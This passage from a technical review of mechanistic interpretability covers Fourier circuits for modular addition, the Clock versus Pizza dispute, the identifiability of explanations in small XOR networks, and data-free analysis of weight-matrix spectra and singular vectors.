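These are strong tests of faithfulness because they intervene inside the network and cover inputs it never saw in training. However, fitting a formula to a neuron does not show why many ReLUs together produce clean waves. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains much of this for a simpler network without attention. Each neuron produces the wave needed for the answer plus unwanted waves, whose positions depend on the neuron's phase (how far its own wave is shifted). The phases of neurons with the same frequency are spread evenly around the circle, so the unwanted waves cancel.

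He and colleagues prove that if an idealised network uses every frequency and squares its inputs instead of applying ReLU, its output has a high peak at the correct answer and two false peaks about half as high at 2a and 2b. For 100 + 50 modulo 113, the false peaks would be at 87 and 100. Squaring is a reasonable stand-in for ReLU here. When they replaced the ReLU in a network already trained to add modulo 23, accuracy stayed at 100% with squaring or the absolute value, but fell to 4%, about chance, with no activation function.

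### What happened before the jump

Because they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for it during training, using two measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept in the scores, so it falls as the algorithm improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when those frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

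Up to about pass 1,400, the network memorised the training pairs and did not use the key frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it was building the algorithm. Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, although the ordinary training and test losses hardly moved. Weight decay then removed most of the memorised solution between passes 9,400 and 14,000, and test accuracy jumped only during this stage.

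The explanation was useful in practice because it revealed a change that ordinary testing missed. But the researchers took the key frequencies from the finished network, and they could not predict when the jump would come. A later section discusses attempts to detect such phase changes without knowing the algorithm. Work by He and colleagues explains where the frequencies come from. Within each neuron, one frequency comes to dominate the others, usually one that starts out large and with its input and output waves already well aligned. The random starting weights therefore determine which frequencies a network uses.

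### Clocks and pizzas

A small change to the network seemed to produce a different algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59. Some had normal attention, and others had attention fixed so that it treated all positions equally. The normal ones appeared to add angles as described above, which the researchers called the Clock algorithm. The others appeared to average the two points on the circle and work from the midpoint, which they called the Pizza algorithm because the midpoint falls inside the circle, in a slice belonging to the right answer. The score of c becomes

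|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The new first factor depends on how far apart the inputs are and is zero when they are opposite each other. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't be used to distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. Using several circles reduces this problem, because inputs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. A Pizza network reached 32.8% accuracy with one circle and 91.4% with three. When the researchers isolated a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula explained 75%.

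Both kinds of network can reach 100% accuracy, so their answers alone do not show which algorithm they use. Zhong and colleagues could move networks from Pizza to Clock by gradually strengthening attention. They also found that only about a third of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles. The others also answered correctly, but Zhong and colleagues left them largely unexplained.

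Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later disputed that Clock and Pizza are different algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they studied all neurons with the same frequency together, just before the ReLU. In both kinds of network, including two that Zhong and colleagues had published, the combined activity formed the same flat disc of midpoints. They conclude that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. If so, step 2 of the original account needs revision, but the circles and the final cosines, which the frequency ablations tested most directly, still hold.

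McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose one description for all these networks, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5 is 14. Because 113 is prime, it has no smaller factors to divide by, but each frequency still narrows the answer to a group of numbers that lie close together on its circle. In the table above, frequency 14 leaves 37, 45 and 53 almost tied, and the other frequencies separate them. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and they observed this growth in trained networks.

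This description is general because it leaves out how a network computes each step. So whether Clock and Pizza count as one algorithm depends partly on how detailed the description is, as explanatory pluralists would expect.

### Networks that combine permutations

The numbers in modular addition form a group, a set of elements with a suitable rule for combining any two of them. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form another, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Two teams trained the same kind of network to combine these rearrangements but gave different explanations of how it works.

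In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argued that the networks use a more general form of the addition algorithm. The networks turn each rearrangement into a matrix, multiply the two matrices and score each answer by how well it matches the product. Mathematicians call such an assignment of matrices a representation, and for modular addition the matrices are rotations of a circle. In the main network, two of these representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores, and using only those two reduced the loss by 70%.

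Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup and found neurons that track where single objects go. Two rearrangements together move the object in place 5 to place 1 if the first moves it to the place from which the second fills place 1. A neuron can check this by giving matching places opposite numbers, such as 2 and −2, so that its input is zero exactly when the places match. There are 25 pairs of starting and final places, and checking them all identifies the combined rearrangement. The rearrangements that move a given object to a given place form a coset, one of the equal-sized blocks into which the group can be divided.

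Both teams supported their accounts with experiments inside the network. Both could succeed partly because the two descriptions overlap mathematically. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), which tries to reconcile them, considers functions that are constant on cosets and also built from a single representation. A neuron that computes such a function fits both descriptions. Stander and colleagues concluded that it is very hard to be confident about an interpretation even in a setting this simple. The next section covers the general problem of identifiability, meaning whether the evidence can single out one explanation.

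Chughtai and colleagues also found that which representations networks learned, and in what order, varied from one training run to another. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) shows that the order becomes predictable when the input encoding makes some representations more prominent than others. But *Math for AI safety* (2026) still lists the general question of which representations a network learns as an open problem.

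### Explanations that shorten proofs

One way to compare explanations is by how much work they save. Running the addition network on all 12,769 pairs proves how accurate it is, but this requires no understanding and soon becomes impractical as the number of possible inputs grows. A network that picks the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63 already has about 16.8 million possible inputs.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) replaces the full check with a shorter one based on an explanation. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe it, researchers write a verifier, a program that takes the weights and the explanation and returns an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach. A good explanation lets the verifier treat many inputs at once. If the explanation misdescribes the network, the guarantee still holds but is weak. The method therefore favors explanations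 that are both simple and faithful.

The 2024 study tested this on small transformers that return the largest of several numbers. More understanding led to shorter proofs, and the strength of the guarantee helped show how faithful an explanation was. The main obstacle was small errors without any pattern. In the addition network, for example, the five cosines explain 95% of the variation in the scores. An ablation can show that the other 5% does no harm on average, but a proof has to allow for the worst case unless it includes a detailed analysis of the errors, and these worst-case errors accumulate from step to step. The study's networks had no MLP, and its proofs led to no substantially new insights, so compact proofs are so far a demanding test of an existing explanation rather than a way to find one.

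### Knowing the mathematics in advance

Researchers found the addition algorithm because they already had the right mathematics. Sines and cosines are a standard tool for anything that repeats, so regular waves in the activations suggested a Fourier transform, which suggested the trigonometric identities. Stander and colleagues made their breakthrough similarly, by noticing that a neuron's values were nearly constant on the cosets of a known subgroup. Researchers choose such tasks because the mathematics is already known. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025), which found the same Fourier algorithm in an older type of network, explains that people already understand what a good solution to modular addition should look like.

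Even other kinds of modular arithmetic are harder to explain than addition. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that some have no known algorithm to look for, and it tracks broad wave patterns in the weights instead.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, reduce this dependence by deriving the right mathematics from the training data. For each value of the first input, they record in a matrix how often each second input occurs with each answer. For modular addition, these matrices all have the same eigenvectors, the Fourier waves. For XOR, an operation that compares two numbers bit by bit, the shared eigenvectors are patterns of +1 and −1 known as the Hadamard basis. Wang and colleagues correctly predicted that a network trained on XOR would develop these patterns.

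This derivation is an advance because it predicts the form of the weights before training instead of recognising it afterwards. Strictly, it covers only the period when the weights are still small. It also starts from the full table of inputs and outputs for a simple operation, and no such table exists for the text that language models train on.

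## A small logic network with many valid explanations

The disputes over modular addition and permutations each involved two candidate explanations. Other explanations might have passed the same tests, but even the networks in those disputes were too large for anyone to check every possibility. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) therefore studied networks small enough for a computer to list the candidates and test each one.

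Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, with 18 connections. An explanation had to specify a set of logic gates, such as AND and OR, and the neurons that compute them. The researchers then counted how many explanations met the field's usual standards.

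### Two ways to search

Some researchers first look for a circuit, a part of the network that can do the task alone, and then work out what its neurons mean. Méloux and colleagues listed every possible circuit, ran each one with the rest of the network deleted, and kept those that made no errors. They then split each neuron's activations into a lower range, read as 0, and an upper range, read as 1, and looked for a logic gate that fitted these values. An interpretation of the circuit passed if every neuron's gate, applied to the values of the neurons feeding it, gave the value read from that neuron.

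Other researchers start with the algorithm, choosing a formula for XOR and looking for neurons that carry its intermediate values. The test here was the interchange intervention described earlier, which copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. XOR has four possible inputs, so there are 16 swaps for each intermediate value, and the network's output had to match the formula's on all of them.

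The table shows what passed in two XOR networks of the same size.

| What the search counted | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits without errors | 85 | 59 |
| Gate readings of those circuits | 45,543 | 114,230 |
| Formulas that passed every swap | 2 of 2 tested | 4 of 56 tested |
| Ways to place those formulas in the network | 159 | 12 |

The swaps were a much stricter test than the gate readings, since they ruled out 52 of the 56 formulas in the second network, but neither search came close to finding a single answer.

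### One circuit, two readings

One of the 59 circuits in the second network has two neurons in each hidden layer. In the first layer, neuron P is 1 unless both inputs are 1, and neuron Q is 1 only if neither is. The neurons in the second layer, R and T, each have three levels of activation:

| Inputs | P | Q | Activation of R | Activation of T | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | middle | middle | 0 |
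| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | low | high | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | high | low | 0 |

A logic gate has only two values, so an analyst must decide whether the middle level counts as 0 or 1. If it counts as 1, R is 1 exactly when the inputs are equal, and the output neuron flips R to get XOR and ignores T. If it counts as 0, T already computes XOR, since it is 1 exactly when the inputs differ, and the output neuron copies T and ignores R.

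Both readings give the right answer for every input and fit the activations of every neuron, but they disagree about the mechanism. Suppose the network runs on the inputs 0 and 1, and a researcher overwrites R with its activation for 1 and 1. The output should change to 0 under the first reading and stay at 1 under the second. The search did not test this, because it only compared gates with activations from ordinary runs. Such an intervention would refute at least one reading, and perhaps both if the output neuron uses R and T together.

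The circuit has 24 readings, but some differ only in ways that don't matter. For example, P is always 1 when Q is 1, so "P or Q" always has the same value as P alone, but the search counted them as different gates. The totals therefore overstate how many meaningfully different explanations there are.

Interventions did not remove the ambiguity either. The formula "A or B, but not both" correctly predicted the result of every activation swap. One neuron in the first layer represented "not both", and either of the other two could represent "A or B". When the network ran on inputs 0 and 1, overwriting either of these two neurons with its activation for inputs 0 and 0 changed the output to 0, as the formula requires. The swaps therefore confirmed the formula but could not determine which neuron represented "A or B".

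### Larger networks

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of gate readings from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced both counts, but going beyond four functions made no further significant difference.

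Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that made no errors, and each could be combined with any valid circuit in the earlier layers. This network is still far smaller than a language model, and nobody can run the exhaustive search on a model that large. The researchers reasonably reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

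### Matching any network to any algorithm

In the XOR search, each intermediate value had to belong to particular neurons. Larger networks may spread a value over many neurons, so researchers often transform a layer's activations into new coordinates, swap some of these and transform the result back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the transformation can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network perfectly, under five assumptions:

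1. The inputs are countable, which means that someone could number them one by one, as with sentences or digital images.
2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
3. At every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
4. The steps of the algorithm fit into the order of the network's layers.
5. The network solves the task.

The network that adds three digits is an example. Its activations for 1, 2 and 3 differ from those for every other input, so a complicated enough transformation can work like a lookup table and label them "x + y = 3", even if the network never adds x and y. When a researcher changes the label to 9, the reverse transformation only has to find some activations that lead to the output 12, and the third assumption guarantees that they exist. The same method works for the hypothesis that the network adds y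 and z first. In both cases the transformation carries out the algorithm, so the match is not evidence of how the network computes the sum.

The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, the second assumption almost surely holds for untrained transformers. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice.

The proof does not show that anyone could find such a transformation, so Sutter and colleagues trained some on Pythia, a family of small language models. In a typical test sentence, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and the model should answer "Juana". The algorithm's only intermediate variable was the order of the names. Pythia models with random weights cannot do this task, so the fifth assumption is false for them, but the researchers still matched them to the algorithm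 with near-perfect accuracy. They also matched a small untrained network on a yes-or-no task with over 80% accuracy.

The learned transformations worked on new sentences but failed when those sentences contained names absent from training. This suggests that the transformations had partly memorised the training names. Researchers can catch such false matches by testing on names left out of training.

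### Restricting the transformation

The most direct remedy is to allow only linear transformations, such as rotations, because the theorem does not apply to them. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the matches found with linear transformations improved roughly as the model learned the task, as one would expect if the matches reflected a real mechanism.

This remedy assumes that networks store their variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, but it describes small recurrent networks that do. Sutter and colleagues think the evidence for some non-linear storage is strong. If they are right, a linear search will miss real mechanisms. A more flexible search may find mechanisms that aren't there, and no principle determines how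 much flexibility to allow.

Linear transformations can also produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some of them link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one test, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations are more restrictive, but they failed to find meaningful variables in tasks that needed more flexibility. Restricting the search to linear transformations is therefore a sensible default, but any match still needs independent checks.

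### Adding criteria

Preferring the simplest explanation did not settle the XOR case, because the two placements of "A or B" use the same formula and the same number of neurons. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

Another criterion is a null control, which means running the same analysis on a network where it should find nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which researchers using standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper recommends comparing a trained network with copies that have random weights. If there were no real effect, the chance that the trained network would score higher than all of 20 random copies would be at most 1 in 21, or about 5%.

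The researchers applied this test to probes that read the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of the language model BERT. Probes on every layer did better than guessing, but the test could not distinguish any of them from probes on 100 random copies of BERT. Among probes that identified parts of speech, only those on the middle layers passed. The same comparison would have revealed the problem with the untrained Pythia models. But a null control only shows whether there is something to explain, so it cannot help us choose between two explanations of a trained network.

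*Dead Salmons* also distinguishes two causes of ambiguity. One is that the permitted explanations are so flexible that many fit the same data, in which case restricting them helps. The other is that the network has several pathways that could each produce the behaviour. Researchers then need more targeted interventions, but they may not know in advance which ones will separate the pathways.

### Accepting several explanations

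Expecting a network to have several good explanations, as explanatory pluralists do, does not resolve the XOR case, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations of the same behaviour at the same level of detail. The reading in which the output neuron uses only R contradicts the one in which it uses only T.

A better form of tolerance is to report every explanation that the evidence allows, as *Dead Salmons* recommends. For the XOR formula, a researcher would report that either of two neurons could carry "A or B". This is less satisfying than a single answer, but it is accurate and shows other researchers what remains to be tested. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also accepts that several alignments can fit, and compares circuits using compressed versions of their internal states.

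Researchers could instead stop looking for the true mechanism and judge explanations by whether they help to predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues give an example from a dispute over swapping activations in larger models. Critics showed that a swap can switch on normally dormant pathways and so give a misleading picture of the mechanism. Defenders replied, among other things, that researchers could still use the resulting explanations to predict and control behaviour.

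Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, object that an explanation that succeeds on the tested inputs may not hold for others. For example, edits to what a model knows can stop working when someone rephrases the question. Two explanations may predict equally well on the tested inputs but differ on others where a failure would be dangerous. The objection is strong when an explanation is meant to support a safety claim, but weak when an engineer can test every case that matters.

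### Firmer foundations

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state three things: the exact quantity they are measuring, the interventions that would measure it, and the set of explanations that their evidence cannot tell apart. They distinguish three kinds of claim, using a model that refuses harmful requests as their example:

- **Association:** certain activations predict whether the model will refuse. A probe can show this.
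- **Intervention:** changing those activations changes how often it refuses. Experiments such as ablation can show this for the inputs tested.
- **Counterfactual:** on one particular request that the model answered, a specific change would have made it refuse. This also requires assumptions about what else stays fixed.

Their pilot study of 186 claims in 50 papers found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence supports. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable findings.

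Ambiguity matters more for some purposes than for others. Steering a model may only require finding the group of directions that together represent a concept, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires finding the individual element. Finding individual elements also requires data in which the concepts vary separately. If sentiment and topic always change together in the examples, no analysis of those examples can separate them.

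Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, make the more modest demand that papers claiming to have found a cause list the assumptions behind the claim, test at least one of them and explain what would change if it failed. None of the 30 papers they audited had a dedicated section for this. The audit is limited because the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details for the full set, but a closer look at ten papers had the same result.

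*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes to address this problem by limiting the effect of what an explanation leaves out. It borrows from renormalisation, a set of methods that physicists use to replace fine detail with a coarser description. An explanation would keep the features that matter for a chosen behaviour and come with a bound, such as a guarantee that changes to the discarded detail cannot alter the behaviour by more than a stated amount. Researchers could then accept explanations that disagree about the detail, because those differences could not have a large effect on the behaviour.

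This would require a natural measure of scale inside the network, a rule for merging fine features into coarse ones, and evidence that the two levels separate. Physicists can often order detail by distance or energy, but nobody knows the equivalent for a language model. Greenspan and colleagues expect rigorous bounds to hold first in toy models and under restricted conditions.

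## What the spectra of weight matrices reveal without any data

Anyone who has a model's weights can compute the singular values of each weight matrix without running the model on any input. This is possible even when the model has billions of weights, too many for anyone to test every circuit. Some researchers use only the singular values, to predict how well a model performs. Others study the corresponding singular vectors and try to work out what each one means.

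### What a random matrix looks like

A matrix of pure noise also has a spectrum, so both approaches need a baseline. Suppose a large matrix has m rows and n columns, with m no larger than n, and its entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ. According to the Marchenko-Pastur law of 1967, nearly all of its singular values lie between

ν₋ = σ(√n − √m) and ν₊ = σ(√n + √m)

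and the density at a value ν between these edges is

P(ν) = √((ν₊² − ν²)(ν² − ν₋²)) / (π m σ² ν)

For a 900 by 3,600 matrix with σ = 0.01, the edges are 0.3 and 0.9, so a singular value of 2 is almost certainly not due to chance. The law therefore provides a null control without requiring random copies of the network.

In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) compared the language models BERT, Pythia and Llama-3.1-8B with this baseline. Query matrices had many singular values above the upper edge, while attention-output matrices stayed close to the random range. To test whether the outliers reflect learning, they compared the singular vectors with the directions along which each layer's input varies on real text. In one BERT layer, vectors with singular values outside the random range overlapped with these directions by more than 0.5, where 1 is perfect alignment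 and chance would give roughly 0.1. The overlap was much lower for vectors with singular values inside the range.

Unusually small singular values also mattered. A random matrix that is far from square has none near zero, so a very small one suggests that training suppressed a direction. In Pythia's MLPs, removing the smallest tenth of the singular values did more damage than removing a tenth from the middle. In BERT, removing the smallest tenth made little difference when done before fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) but sharply reduced accuracy when done afterwards. Deleting small singular values to compress a model or, as a later section describes, to remove memorised text can therefore harm the model's performance.

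Comparison with the baseline detects learning, but weights that training left unchanged can still be important. Staats and colleagues also trained an image classifier whose first two layers stayed frozen at their random starting values. When they removed singular values making up 80% of the total from those layers, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance, while a fully trained one kept an accuracy of about 50%. The later layers had apparently come to depend on the random details of the frozen ones.

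### Fitting the tail

Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, summarise the upper part of a spectrum with a single number. They square the singular values of a matrix W, which gives the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW, and fit a power law to the largest ones:

ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(−α), for λ between λmin and λmax

Eigenvalues of twice the size are four times rarer if α is 2 and sixteen times rarer if α is 4. A low α therefore means a heavy tail, in which very large eigenvalues are relatively common.

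To find α, an analyst tries many values of λmin. For a tail of K eigenvalues with no upper limit, the best-fitting exponent is

α = 1 + K / Σ ln(λᵢ/λmin)

For example, the eigenvalues 1, 2, 4 and 8 give α = 1 + 4/4.16, or about 1.96. The analyst keeps the λmin for which the fitted curve is closest to the actual distribution. Doubling every eigenvalue leaves α unchanged, so α measures the shape of the spectrum and not its scale.

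According to the underlying theory, heavy-tailed self-regularisation, well-trained layers have heavy-tailed spectra because they capture correlations of many sizes. Their α should be near 2. An α far above 6 suggests that the layer is poorly trained or that its spectrum doesn't follow a power law.

Martin and colleagues tested these ideas on hundreds of public models, using only the weights and the published test scores. Their main measure, weighted alpha, multiplies each layer's α by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue and averages the results over the layers. The table shows how much of the variation in test error (R²) weighted alpha explained within four series of image classifiers, and how much the largest eigenvalues explained alone.

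| Series | Models | Weighted alpha | Largest eigenvalues alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

These correlations are impressive for a method that uses no data, but three of the series have six models or fewer, and in two of them the simpler measure did slightly better. The summary of a wider comparison left out architectures in which the measures did not correlate positively with test error, so we can't tell from it how often the method fails. The researchers advise caution when comparing very different architectures.

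The plain average of α was better than weighted alpha at spotting a badly trained model. OpenAI trained its original GPT on poorer data than GPT-2-small, which has the same number of layers. α reached 12 in some of GPT's layers but never exceeded 6 in GPT-2-small. Weighted alpha wrongly ranked GPT as the better model, with a score of 7.0 against 9.6 for GPT-2-small, because many of GPT's matrices had abnormally small largest eigenvalues.

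### When the correlation reverses

Suppose two shallow networks have α values of 3.0 and 2.8 and accuracies of 80% and 82%, while two deep ones have α values of 4.0 and 3.8 and accuracies of 90% and 92%. At each depth, the network with the lower α is more accurate, but across all four networks a higher α goes with higher accuracy, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

In *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, Martin and Mahoney (2021) analysed about 150 image classifiers, grouped by depth, from a contest on predicting test accuracy. Within every group, α fell as accuracy rose, as the theory predicts. In one of the contest's two tasks, this trend reversed when they pooled the groups. Traditional theory expects better models to have smaller norms, but the largest eigenvalue followed that trend only in the pooled data for the same task, not within the groups.

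They attribute the reversal to the two measures responding to different changes. α measures the shape of the spectrum, which reflects training settings such as batch size and weight decay, while the largest eigenvalue measures its scale, which reflects architectural changes such as depth. The reversal disappeared when they used weighted alpha, which combines the two measures.

This is a reasonable fix for the contest models, but the GPT comparison shows that adding scale can also make a correct ranking wrong. A user therefore needs to know how the candidate models differ before choosing a measure, and someone who downloads a model of unknown origin often doesn't. The paradox also illustrates why a correlation across models does not show that a low α causes good performance.

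*SETOL* (Martin and Hinrichs, 2025) tries to supply the missing theory. It adapts a classic model from statistical physics, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher, by replacing the idealised teacher with the measured spectrum of a real layer. The resulting formulas for a layer's quality account for both α and weighted alpha. The paper treats α = 2 as ideal and as the apparent boundary between generalising and overfitting, so a lower α is no longer always better. It also derives a second condition for ideal learning, based on one step of renormalisation, the method mentioned in the previous section.

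The two conditions agreed well in a small three-layer network and in large pretrained models. This agreement supports the theory, but less strongly than a correct prediction about an independently measured quantity would, because both conditions are calculated from the same eigenvalues.

### A layer made of quadratic forms

α depends only on a layer's singular values, not its singular vectors, so no theory of α can reveal what the layer computes. Replacing all the singular vectors with random ones would leave α unchanged but make the layer useless.

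The vectors are easiest to read in a bilinear MLP, which *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms et al., 2025) proposes as a replacement for the usual kind. A SwiGLU layer applies a nonlinear function to one of two parallel paths, then multiplies the paths together. A bilinear layer leaves out that function, so the activation of neuron a is (wₐ·x)(vₐ·x), where x is the layer's input and wₐ and vₐ are the neuron's two lists of input weights.

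Consider one output y, such as the score for the digit 5, which adds up the neurons with output weights uₐ. We can collect all the weights into one matrix Q:

y = Σₐ uₐ(wₐ·x)(vₐ·x) = xᵀQx
Q = ½ Σₐ uₐ(wₐvₐᵀ + vₐwₐᵀ)

The entries of Q specify how much each pair of inputs contributes when multiplied together. Q is symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors eᵢ with real eigenvalues λᵢ, and the output becomes

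y = Σᵢ λᵢ(eᵢ·x)²

Each eigenvector is a pattern. The layer measures how strongly the input matches the pattern, squares the result, and adds or subtracts that square according to the sign of the eigenvalue. This rewriting is exact, and the patterns do not interact.

For example, one neuron that multiplies two inputs, y = x₁x₂, has a Q with rows (0, ½) and (½, 0). Its eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues ½ and −½, which gives

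y = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

With inputs 3 and 2, the output is 6.25 − 0.25 = 6. With inputs 1 and 0, the two terms cancel. The output is zero unless both inputs are present, so the pair of eigenvectors works like a logical AND.

### Digits and adversarial masks

Pearce and colleagues trained image classifiers with a single bilinear layer. For the digit 5, the two leading positive eigenvectors matched its horizontal top stroke in different positions, and the next two matched its lower part. Negative eigenvectors matched features that count against a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right. In a clothing classifier, the eigenvectors mostly detected edges, such as the gap between trouser legs. Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues per digit were large, and discarding all but a handful of eigenvectors reduced accuracy by only about 0.01%. The leading eigenvectors were similar across training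 runs, with cosine similarities of about 0.8 to 0.9.

People can easily see strokes in a blurry picture, so a task with a known answer is a better test. In one interpretability challenge, researchers had to discover the rule behind a classifier that answered "true" if an image resembled a particular 1 or its negative. Earlier solvers had needed the training images and a hint. When Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same labels, it had one dominant eigenvector, which looked like the target. The network squares the match between an image and this eigenvector, so a strong negative match counts as much as a positive one, which is why images resembling the negative also count as "true". This result does not extend to the challenge's original network, which was not bilinear.

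They also used the eigenvectors to construct adversarial masks, faint patterns that, when added to an image, make a classifier misread it. Adding an eigenvector for the digit 3 might also activate patterns for other digits, so they used the weights alone to calculate a mask that matches one chosen eigenvector and is perpendicular to the other leading ones. The masks reduced accuracy much more than randomly shuffled versions did, and shifted the classifier's answers towards the chosen digit.

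The eigenvectors of a classifier trained without added noise showed that it relied on pixels at the outer edge of the image, where digits rarely appear. A mask confined to those pixels made the classifier misclassify images. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because it predicted a failure on altered images that were not used to find the eigenvectors.

### A circuit for "not"

A middle layer of a language model has no predefined output classes such as digits. Pearce and colleagues therefore took output directions from sparse autoencoders, which need text to train, so this part of their work depends on data.

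The main example comes from a six-layer bilinear transformer trained on simple children's stories. One output feature promotes words such as "good" and "safe" after a negation such as "not". It responds only when one input feature indicates a negation and another was promoting negative words such as "bad". The matrix Q for this output has two eigenvalues that stand out, 0.62 and −0.66, and they work like the AND in the small example. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel. When a negation is also present, the positive contribution is larger.

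An estimate from these two eigenvectors alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's true activation, or 0.76 when the feature was active. The estimate captures the main interaction but leaves out a good deal. The researchers say they cherry-picked this circuit, but across many features in three bilinear transformers, two eigenvectors usually gave a correlation above 0.75 on inputs where the feature was active.

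### Singular vectors of ordinary transformers

Most current language models don't use bilinear layers, so analysts study the singular vectors of their matrices instead. They can multiply a vector by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into token scores and check whether the highest-scoring tokens share a theme. *Traveling Words* (2023) reports that they did for none of the attention heads in GPT-2's layer 0, one head in layer 5, and most heads in layer 11. For one late head, the tokens mostly concerned jobs and industries. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) gives similar examples from the last four layers of a CLIP image model, including a vector that matched "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter".

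Late layers are easier to read partly because little computation remains between them and the output. In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) tested this on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. They split each matrix into blocks of columns, took the leading singular vectors of each block, added them to the residual stream and compared the change in token scores with the direct reading. For MLPs, the correlation was about zero in the first six layers and 0.91 in the last. A list of tokens from an early layer may therefore look meaningful but indicate little about the vector's effect on the output.

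Manvi and Tajreen also found that singular vectors of blocks captured more of what the model writes on real text than those of the whole matrix. In the MLP of layer 12, each block vector captured about 12% on average, and each whole-matrix vector about 1.5%. This comparison favours the blocks, because the singular vectors of one matrix are perpendicular and must share a total of 100%, while vectors from different blocks can capture the same part repeatedly.

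*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* pairs singular vectors of GPT-2's MLP matrices into "detectors" of input patterns and "effectors" that influence the output. This method is far quicker than training a second network and describes the matrices exactly. But it does not yet describe the layer, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately between the two matrices.

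Attention scores have no such obstacle. If M is the product of a head's query and key matrices, its score for tokens r and s is

rᵀMs = Σₖ σₖ(r·uₖ)(vₖ·s)

where σₖ are the singular values and uₖ and vₖ the singular vectors. Each term is large only if r matches uₖ and s matches vₖ. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, trained a toy head to attend when one feature was present in r and another in s. Its largest singular value then belonged to a pair of vectors that matched these two features. They prove that the match is exact if the features are spread evenly in all directions, and approximate if they overlap only moderately.

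Nobody knows the true features of real models, so Franco and colleagues tested a prediction. If singular vectors match features, only a few terms of the sum should be needed to explain why a head attends to a given token. In the Pythia heads that identify who receives an object, as in the earlier sentence about Juana and Kristi, one to four terms were typically enough. The pattern developed during training and disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors without changing the singular values. This rules out a few large singular values as the cause, but the result is still indirect evidence that singular vectors match features.

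*Beyond Components* (2025) reports that a single head can perform several functions along different singular directions, though some directions remain hard to interpret. One reason may be that singular vectors must be perpendicular to one another. The three features in the earlier example of superposition are 120 degrees apart, so at most one of them can coincide with a singular vector. Singular vectors are also unstable when their singular values are nearly equal, because a tiny change in the weights can then mix them.

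### How the two uses answer the five questions

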